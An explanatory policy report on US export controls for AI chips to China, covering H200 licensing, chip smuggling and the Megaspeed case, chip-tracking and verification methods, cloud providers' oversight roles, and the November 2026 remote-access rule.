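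Estimates for the autumn are hard to reconcile. According to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October. If an H200 costs $30,000, that equals 80,000 chips. If the sales covered all 600,000, each chip would have cost $4,000, which is implausibly low. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or it recorded them in another quarter, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

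On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China and had left those sales out of its forecast. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* noted that the company did not explain why or say whether it might resume the shipments. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

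As of early December 2026, the January rule remains in force, but Nvidia is not using it. Sales of Blackwell chips to China are still banned, though Trump suggested in November that he might allow them in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Officials and business leaders in Washington disagree about what to do next. According to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), one camp, which includes Huang, believes that selling China good American chips weakens its incentive to make its own. The other wants to cut China off from the chips behind the leading models.

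Events in 2026 complicate the arguments both for and against selling accelerator chips to China. China kept restricting imports after Washington offered a chip faster than Huawei's best, so sales may do little to keep China dependent on US chips. For much of the year, Beijing also kept out H200s that Washington had approved, so a US ban would have changed less than the licensing figures suggest, at least while Beijing's policy lasted.

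### How many chips reach China without a licence

Diversion means moving controlled chips to an unauthorised buyer or country. Estimates of its scale vary widely because the people involved hide it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals, so the median is much less certain than it looks. A separate Financial Times investigation found that Chinese buyers had obtained at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban.

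If the 140,000 smuggled chips were all as fast as an H100, they would provide about a seventh as much compute as Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That could be enough for several large training runs. But the United States approved more than six times as many chips for China in the six months to May 2026, so its licensing decisions could affect China's supply more than even successful enforcement against smugglers.

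Prosecutions give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers worth about $390 million. That December the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of H100s and H200s that the defendants had exported or tried to export. One company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 the department charged three people connected with a US server maker over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. It alleges that some of them went on to China. The defendants who have not pleaded guilty may yet be acquitted. The totals are also a poor guide to how much the authorities missed.

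Nvidia used to dismiss concerns about chip diversion. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the company later said it had tested and sampled data centres around the world without finding any. Sampling can miss diversion that affects few sites. If 5% of data centres had lost chips to diversion and Nvidia inspected 20 at random, it would have a 36% chance of finding no diversion (0.95<sup>20</sup>), even if every inspection was perfect. Location checks built into chips might give better evidence.

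### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. A joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, gives the main dates of the case:

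| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company's sites |
| After June 2025 | Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

The US government did not put Megaspeed on its own blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026, when it also added six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These were the first additions since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed additions to avoid upsetting relations with China. BIS now refuses applications to supply the seven companies by default, though suppliers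 had 30 days to complete eligible shipments already on their way, according to HeadTopics' *US blacklists Megaspeed amid probe into illegal Nvidia chip exports*.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Outlook India's *Colette Kress Takes The Nvidia Helm As Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Scandal*. US officials reportedly suspect the former Megaspeed head of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The article notes that no public investigation has established that she did, or that Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation.

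Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump intervened. The board said senior US officials had given it information that made it confident his return posed no risk to national security, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

On 1 December Huang answered questions from two congressional committees in private. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not deny that smuggling had occurred, and he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why it had stopped selling to it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had admitted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Huang maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge",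 according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*. The committees had not released a transcript against which to check these accounts.

Until November 2026, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence. The Biden administration had introduced a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but in May 2025, days before it took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the requirement. The rule of 16 November 2026 formally replaced it with a licence requirement for sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

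### Nvidia as a single point of control

A government that controls AI chips through Nvidia has the advantage of dealing with one American company whose products nearly everyone wants. Nvidia can also act faster than the government. Without having to prove a crime, it cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted that company.

Nvidia's no-sell list binds only Nvidia, whereas an Entity List designation applies to every supplier of goods under US jurisdiction, including AMD and the companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. Many of Nvidia's chips reach their final owner through these server makers, so Nvidia may know its direct customer well but know little about the eventual user. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records, which makes the list look more like a quick way to respond to official suspicion than an independent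 safeguard.

How much export controls cost Nvidia depends partly on how scarce its chips are. When customers want more than it can make, a chip refused to one buyer can go to another. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders. Refusing customers would cost Nvidia much more if supply caught up with demand. Each restriction on the H20, by contrast, meant a direct loss because that chip had no other market.

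Huang has consistently argued for more sales to China. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure", said they had driven Chinese companies to improve their own chips, and estimated that the Chinese market would be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Nvidia's falling share of that market is poor evidence of failure, because the controls were meant to reduce its sales there. His point about Chinese competitors deserves more weight, although Nvidia stood to gain if officials accepted it. In December 2026 he still wanted permission to sell Blackwell chips to China.

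Nvidia has since created a board committee on national security and export controls, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports, and begun looking for a chief compliance officer. These changes might improve its checks on customers, but the company will still be policing sales it profits from.

### Custom chips and Nvidia's falling share

Nvidia also controls less of the world's AI chip supply than it once did. It has nearly two thirds, Google has a quarter and Huawei has 3%, according to Epoch AI figures cited in HeadTopics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. Google's share comes from its TPUs, which Broadcom helps it design. Amazon has its own accelerator, Trainium, and Meta and Microsoft design chips for themselves in smaller numbers.

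Labs have begun to use these alternatives on a large scale. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs, and it also trains models on Trainium. The same month, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans to finish deploying 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators by the end of 2029. These are only plans so far, and OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia.

This shift does little to weaken export controls, because BIS applies the same limits to every designer's chips. Google's Ironwood TPU has a TPP of about 37,000, well above the limit for case-by-case licences. Google and Amazon are American companies that have mostly kept their accelerators in their own data centres, where the chips are harder to divert than those sold to hundreds of customers. BIS would have to watch more companies but would have authority over all of them.

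The shift matters more for a government that wants to restrain a domestic lab. At the end of 2025, Google's TPUs provided more than twice as much compute as OpenAI was using. If the government ordered Nvidia to stop supplying Google, DeepMind could continue on TPUs. Anthropic could move some of its work to TPUs and Trainium, while SpaceXAI, whose data centres run on Nvidia's chips, would have far fewer options. An order to Nvidia would therefore most harm the labs without alternative chips, whether or not their models were the most dangerous. To treat the labs equally, the government would also have to give orders to Google and Amazon, or to TSMC and the memory makers that supply all three companies.

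## Tracking chips and verifying how they are used

Export controls on AI chips would be harder to evade if governments knew where the chips were after the first sale and what they were computing. Two papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development, describe ways to find out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready each method is. A "high" rating means no technological hurdle remains, while "low" means the method lacks even a working prototype and important details are still undefined.

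| Method | Status, December 2026 | Readiness, according to Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips from factory to data centre | Proposed | High |
| Inspections of data centres | In use, case by case | High |
| Location checks | In use as software; tamper-resistant version proposed | Low for the tamper-resistant version |
| Operating licences built into hardware | Proposed | Low |
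| Workload controls at the data centre | Proposed | High |
| Workload controls built into chips | Proposed | Low |

### Registries and inspections

According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, so officials could record each chip in a registry as it leaves the factory and require every later owner to report a sale or a move. They think a registry could be running in less than a year. Manufacturers' sales records already contain some of this information, but Scher and Thiergart knew of no central register of the millions of AI chips already in use.

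Owners can lie to a registry, so inspectors would need to visit data centres and look for a random sample of the registered chips. The sample can be small:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>sample size</sup>

If 5% of the chips in a data centre are missing, inspectors who check 59 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% are missing, they need to check 299 for the same chance. These numbers hold for a data centre of almost any size, provided that the inspectors choose which chips to check and can confirm the identity of each one. Cameras could monitor the chips between visits, and nuclear weapons treaties offer a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring.

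Governments and companies have so far inspected only particular sites. US and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed's data centres in June 2025, and Nvidia says it checks some customers' sites after delivery. No international body routinely inspects AI data centres.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check relies on the limited speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so:

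greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres of the server. (Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, which would raise this limit to 150 kilometres.)

In practice the check is less accurate, because cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds a delay. The server measures only the total response time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. If the response takes 5 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 500 kilometres.

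Timing a chip's replies to a server is often precise enough to identify the country the chip is in, but not the building. Singapore is more than 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a reply to a server there within 20 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on the mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in little more than 1 millisecond to show the same.

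A chip can delay its reply to a server and appear farther away than it is, but it cannot appear closer, because it cannot make the signal travel faster. The main danger is that someone extracts the chip's private key and lets another device near the server answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 has such a key but doubt it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

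Google's parent company already tracks its TPUs across its own data centres, according to a Reuters report based on two sources and cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, says prototypes of such checks work on H100s.

Nvidia's version is part of Fleet Intelligence, a free software service for monitoring data-centre chips. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that it compares a chip's response times with expected values, and Wccftech reports that it indicates which country the chip is in. The software was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States. BIS could then use the results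 in audits.

The service covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, less than 2% of the 5.9 million accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse to install the service.

Fleet Intelligence can test cryptographically whether a chip is genuine and unaltered, but according to Nvidia's technical introduction, the test works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It does not work on the older H100 and H200, the chips in the $160 million smuggling case.

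The customer has to install the software, so it works best for an honest company that wants to prove where its chips are. Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking a low rating, but they meant the harder task of making secure hardware that a hostile owner could not easily fool.

### Licences built into hardware

Chips could also be designed to work only with permission. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, proposed rules to stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls, according to Reuters. In one possible design, a regulator would send each chip a signed licence that expires after a set time. The chip would check the signature when it starts and would slow down or stop once the licence ran out. A smuggler could still move the chip, but would need a new licence from the regulator to keep using it.

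No government has required such licences for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe one way to add them to existing hardware, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. A small secure processor sits beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure, which could destroy the accelerator if anyone tried to open it. They estimate that a version for location checks would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. Building better security into new accelerators would take at least two years, and replacing most of the chips in use would take more than another year.

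Buyers have good reason to object to a hardware licence. The issuing government could use it to shut down a foreign customer's data centre during a trade dispute, and anyone who stole the signing key could shut it down too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft Chip Security Act avoided mandatory "kill switches" and deferred the study of methods such as slowing a chip down.

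### Distinguishing training from inference

Even a complete record of where the world's chips are would not show which ones were training a large model. A data centre could show that it had not trained one by accounting for its chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran). A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, so to rule out a run of that size, it would have to prove that it used at least a fifth of them for something else.

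Inspectors could check a chip owner's account of how it used its chips by rerunning a random sample of the jobs it declared and comparing the results. The owner won't want to give its code and data to a rival, so Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order". Inspectors could instead infer the type of work from measurements such as power use, but a state could disguise training to look like something else.

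Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. They suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. This would allow inference, because text takes up little space, but obstruct training across many groups, which have to keep exchanging model updates.

Suppose each group's outside link carries 1 megabyte per second. If each word or part of a word takes 4 bytes, the group could send 250,000 per second. A full set of 16-bit updates for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes, which would take 39 hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so a limit that works today might not work in a few years.

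Scher and Thiergart think these limits would need physical access to the data centre but only minor changes to existing technology. Nobody has yet used them to enforce an agreement. Barnett and colleagues gave their "high" rating to a mixed group of data-centre controls, including simple kill switches, so it doesn't show that inspectors can reliably recognise training.

Recognising training may also become less useful. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone, so inspectors would have to monitor inference as well.

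### The Chip Security Act and how buyers respond

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, days after prosecutors announced the $2.5 billion server case. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation because it did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off.

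That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. The department would choose among them, so the law could result in anything from paperwork to a worldwide network of location servers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move evidence first.

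Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment on his account, but it announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet voted on the final package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

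Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to its maker. In July 2025, two months after the bill was introduced, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Beijing also wanted to promote domestic chips, so the tracking proposals may have been a convenient argument against buying the H20 rather than the main reason. Either way, if a Chinese company buys Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, American tracking systems cannot cover the computing it does on them.

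Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, makes a broader version of this argument. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. But satellite buyers had other suppliers, while Nvidia still has more orders than it can fill.

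Tracking can also help a seller if it makes a licence easier to get. Advanced chips in Malaysia have required a US licence since November. The head of sales at an American server company with a hub there said the company would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

### Tracking chips or monitoring data centres

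Two rival governments could try to verify an agreement by finding and monitoring large data centres, or by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart would do both but rely mainly on tracking chips. They assume that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating, so inspectors cannot count on it to declare every site.

A state breaking a treaty could split a training run among several data centres to make it harder to detect. A 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 90 days needs 32,500 H100s. If these were divided among seven sites, each would draw about 6 megawatts before cooling, which is much harder to pick out than a single site drawing 41. Training across several sites is less efficient, but the state may accept that. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret data centres might find those with more than 50,000 AI chips, but would probably miss smaller ones among the tens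 of thousands of ordinary data centres.

New chips all come from a few factories. If inspectors count them there and keep track of them afterwards, they can tell if some go missing without knowing where a secret data centre is. A government that regulates its own companies has an easier task, because those companies usually have no secret sites and risk prosecution if they hide one. Such a government may learn enough by monitoring declared data centres and asking cloud providers for their customer records.

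In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely less on any single method, proposing six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and the layers were fully independent, a violation would go undetected about 1.6% of the time.

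The two approaches complement each other because several of those layers work only on chips that inspectors know about. Whistleblowers are an exception, since they can reveal undeclared chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report chip smuggling with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Chips that a tracking system would miss

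Chips already sold are the largest gap. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and retrofitting them with secure hardware would require finding them first. If 1% stayed hidden, their owners would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each. As companies bought new chips, the hidden ones would make up a smaller share of the total but remain just as useful to their owners. Barnett adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

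Chips made outside the monitored factories are a smaller gap today, but that gap could grow. American law can require tracking in Nvidia's products, but not in the Ascend accelerators that SMIC makes for Huawei. Only an agreement that let inspectors into Chinese factories would cover those chips. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, as long as it stays concentrated in a few places.

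Tampering could undermine checks even on chips that inspectors know about. An owner might alter the monitoring software, extract a key or open a sealed device, and a government could secretly weaken the design before the chips leave the factory. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in another country, and inspectors would have to visit to find out. Barnett suggests that if two governments stopped trusting the monitoring altogether, they could disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power was off. They would then also lose the benefits of running existing models.

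## Cloud providers as record keepers and enforcers

A cloud company bills customers by the chip and the hour, so it already keeps many of the records that a government would otherwise have to get by tracking chips. It can also stop a customer's work by closing an account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that governments use both abilities. It describes four roles for compute providers, the companies that run large AI data centres: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Among customers, the proposal concerns only those with enough compute to build or run frontier models. It also covers companies that use their data centres only for their own work, because otherwise a company like Meta could avoid the rules by having no customers.

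### What a data-centre operator can see

Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found large differences in what providers know and how easily customers can deceive them:

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, payment details, internet address | Yes | Often |
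| Hardware rented | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| Measurements of each server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not arise |

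A customer can give a cloud provider a false name, but it can't hide that it used 10,000 chips for a month rather than 100. Providers normally choose not to look at a customer's code or data unless they have the customer's permission, need to keep the machines running, or are under a legal order. They therefore can't check whether a customer is following a rule about the content of training data, such as biological sequences, unless the customer cooperates.

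### Securing systems and keeping records

A provider guards its buildings, updates the software built into its hardware and keeps customers separate on its network. It can see who enters a server hall and which connections reach its machines, but not whether a lab's employees share passwords or copy model weights to a laptop. Heim and colleagues think current measures protect a careful customer against most opportunistic attackers but are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. They suggest stricter standards for data centres that can train frontier models. One provider's improvements would protect every lab that rents from it.

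Record keeping requires little new work, because providers already collect the information for billing and maintenance. A government could use combined figures to follow national trends in compute use. After an accident, investigators could find out who had rented the chips used for a particular model. Heim and colleagues would leave most of the detail with the provider until a regulator had legal grounds to request it, and would require automatic reports only for events such as a very large training run.

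### Verifying customers and their work

Cloud providers can check who a customer is, how much compute it uses and what kind of work it is doing. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish the customer's identity and who owns it. Banks run these checks too, and may commission an intelligence report on the owners of a risky client. A cloud company could afford similar checks on its largest AI customers because there are few of them.

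The bill alone sets an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done. Even at full rated speed, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the customer cannot have completed a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run with those chips. But a customer could move a run from one provider to the next. If it used 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation for 18 days at each of five providers in turn, each provider would record only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to look at the rate of use as well as the total. A customer using 32,500 H100s at once would stand out even if it left after 18 days.

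To identify the type of work, a provider can look for the usual signs of frontier training: tens of thousands of chips that stay steadily busy, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Classifiers trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs in an MIT dataset could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy, and others have worked well using only power draw. However, researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and a customer with something to hide would change its usage patterns.

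Even a classifier that is 95% accurate could cause many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year and ten are undeclared frontier training runs. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them, but would also flag about 500 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that providers follow up on doubtful cases before reporting anyone. Providers would also have to update the classifiers as training methods changed.

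In future, a customer might be able to prove facts about its work without revealing the work itself. The H100 and some other processors have a "trusted execution environment", a protected mode in which the chip can confirm what code it ran while keeping the code and data private. A lab could use this to show that it had run a required safety test. As of 2024, developers had not fully demonstrated these methods in commercial use.

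### Enforcing rules

A cloud provider can delay access until a customer shows that it has notified the government of a training run. It can also reduce the number of chips the customer can use, pause a job or close the account. The provider doesn't need to discover a violation itself, since the police or a regulator could supply the evidence. But it normally can't block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone, because it can't see which model is running.

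Access decisions can therefore affect much legitimate work. Heim and colleagues say governments would need formal rules on when a developer may lose access, a channel for sending orders to providers and a clear division of responsibility. They also want developers to have a way to appeal decisions and correct violations. In 2024 the US government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's training run on the grounds that the model might later be dangerous.

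### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI began to give cloud providers some of these duties. It told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required US providers and foreign resellers of their services to run customer-identification programmes and find out who ultimately owned each customer.

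The proposal applied to all foreign customers, including those that rented ordinary servers. Heim and colleagues report objections that it would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American providers less competitive. The researchers would instead check only customers with frontier-scale compute, but would include Americans, because a domestic lab can also build a dangerous model. The executive order required American developers to report their own large training runs but did not specify how the government would check the reports.

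Extending the checks to Americans would probably have required a new law, because the proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control transactions with foreign persons after declaring a national emergency. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

### When Chinese firms could rent chips they could not buy

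American export controls created demand for rented chips. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly address whether this covered a data centre's rental service. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best accelerators therefore appeared free to rent them in Malaysia.

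Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. These rankings may overstate how much compute those countries have, since smugglers probably sent some of the chips on to China. Megaspeed was one of the companies in the region that rented chips to Chinese customers.

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control where AI data centres were built by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). For many other countries, BIS would usually have approved licences up to a national cap. A customer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s.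 Trusted companies could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Its repeal in November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement, the data-centre authorisations and the controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS kept the foreign direct product rule that covers advanced chips worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

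### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the replacement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of compute to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS decides these applications case by case, but it still presumes it will refuse licences for chips that Chinese companies want to own abroad. A Chinese company may therefore find it easier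 to rent H200s from a Malaysian operator than to put its own in Malaysia.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centres", which share resources and work as one system, even if the only link between them is digital. According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply when the direct customer is not from a restricted country but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, the rule could cover a data centre where a Singaporean developer rented 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese client.

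Exporters must obtain information about a data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier of a Malaysian data centre therefore has a financial reason to collect information that BIS might struggle to get from the data centre itself.

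The rule also covers changes of use after export. If an operator buys chips for local banks and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The same applies if it bought the chips second-hand. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

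Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for this period. The threat of restrictions gives an operator that needs more American chips next year a stronger reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it wants.

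Compute used only for "commercial recommender systems" is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content, for example in an online shop or a video app. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The same accelerators can run both kinds of system, and a provider normally can't read the customer's code to tell which is running. The provider would have to rely on the customer's declaration and perhaps on patterns of chip use.

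The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the chips are for. Companies headquartered in the United States, and their subsidiaries, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but it still needs a licence if it will rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates is subject to a licence requirement, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

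The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent American chips in Virginia without breaking this rule. The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have covered that company, since it applied to foreign customers of US providers.

### How much compute the threshold allows

National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s exceed 12 million TPP. At 40% utilisation, the 758 H100s would perform:

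758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second

They would need about 386 days for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and more than ten years for 10<sup>26</sup>. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold would therefore have little chance of training a frontier model at that site. It could still adapt an existing model or run one for its customers.

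The threshold is also low by other measures. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting them today would require a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice the new threshold every year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to pay special attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas the 95 servers needed to hold 758 H100s draw about 1 megawatt before cooling.

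A customer might still avoid the threshold by renting from unrelated operators. Renting 700 H100s from each of fifty data centres would give it 35,000. This would work badly for training, which needs fast links between chips, but quite well for inference. If the data centres were not linked, BIS would have to show that one Chinese company was behind several customers before it could see the pattern.

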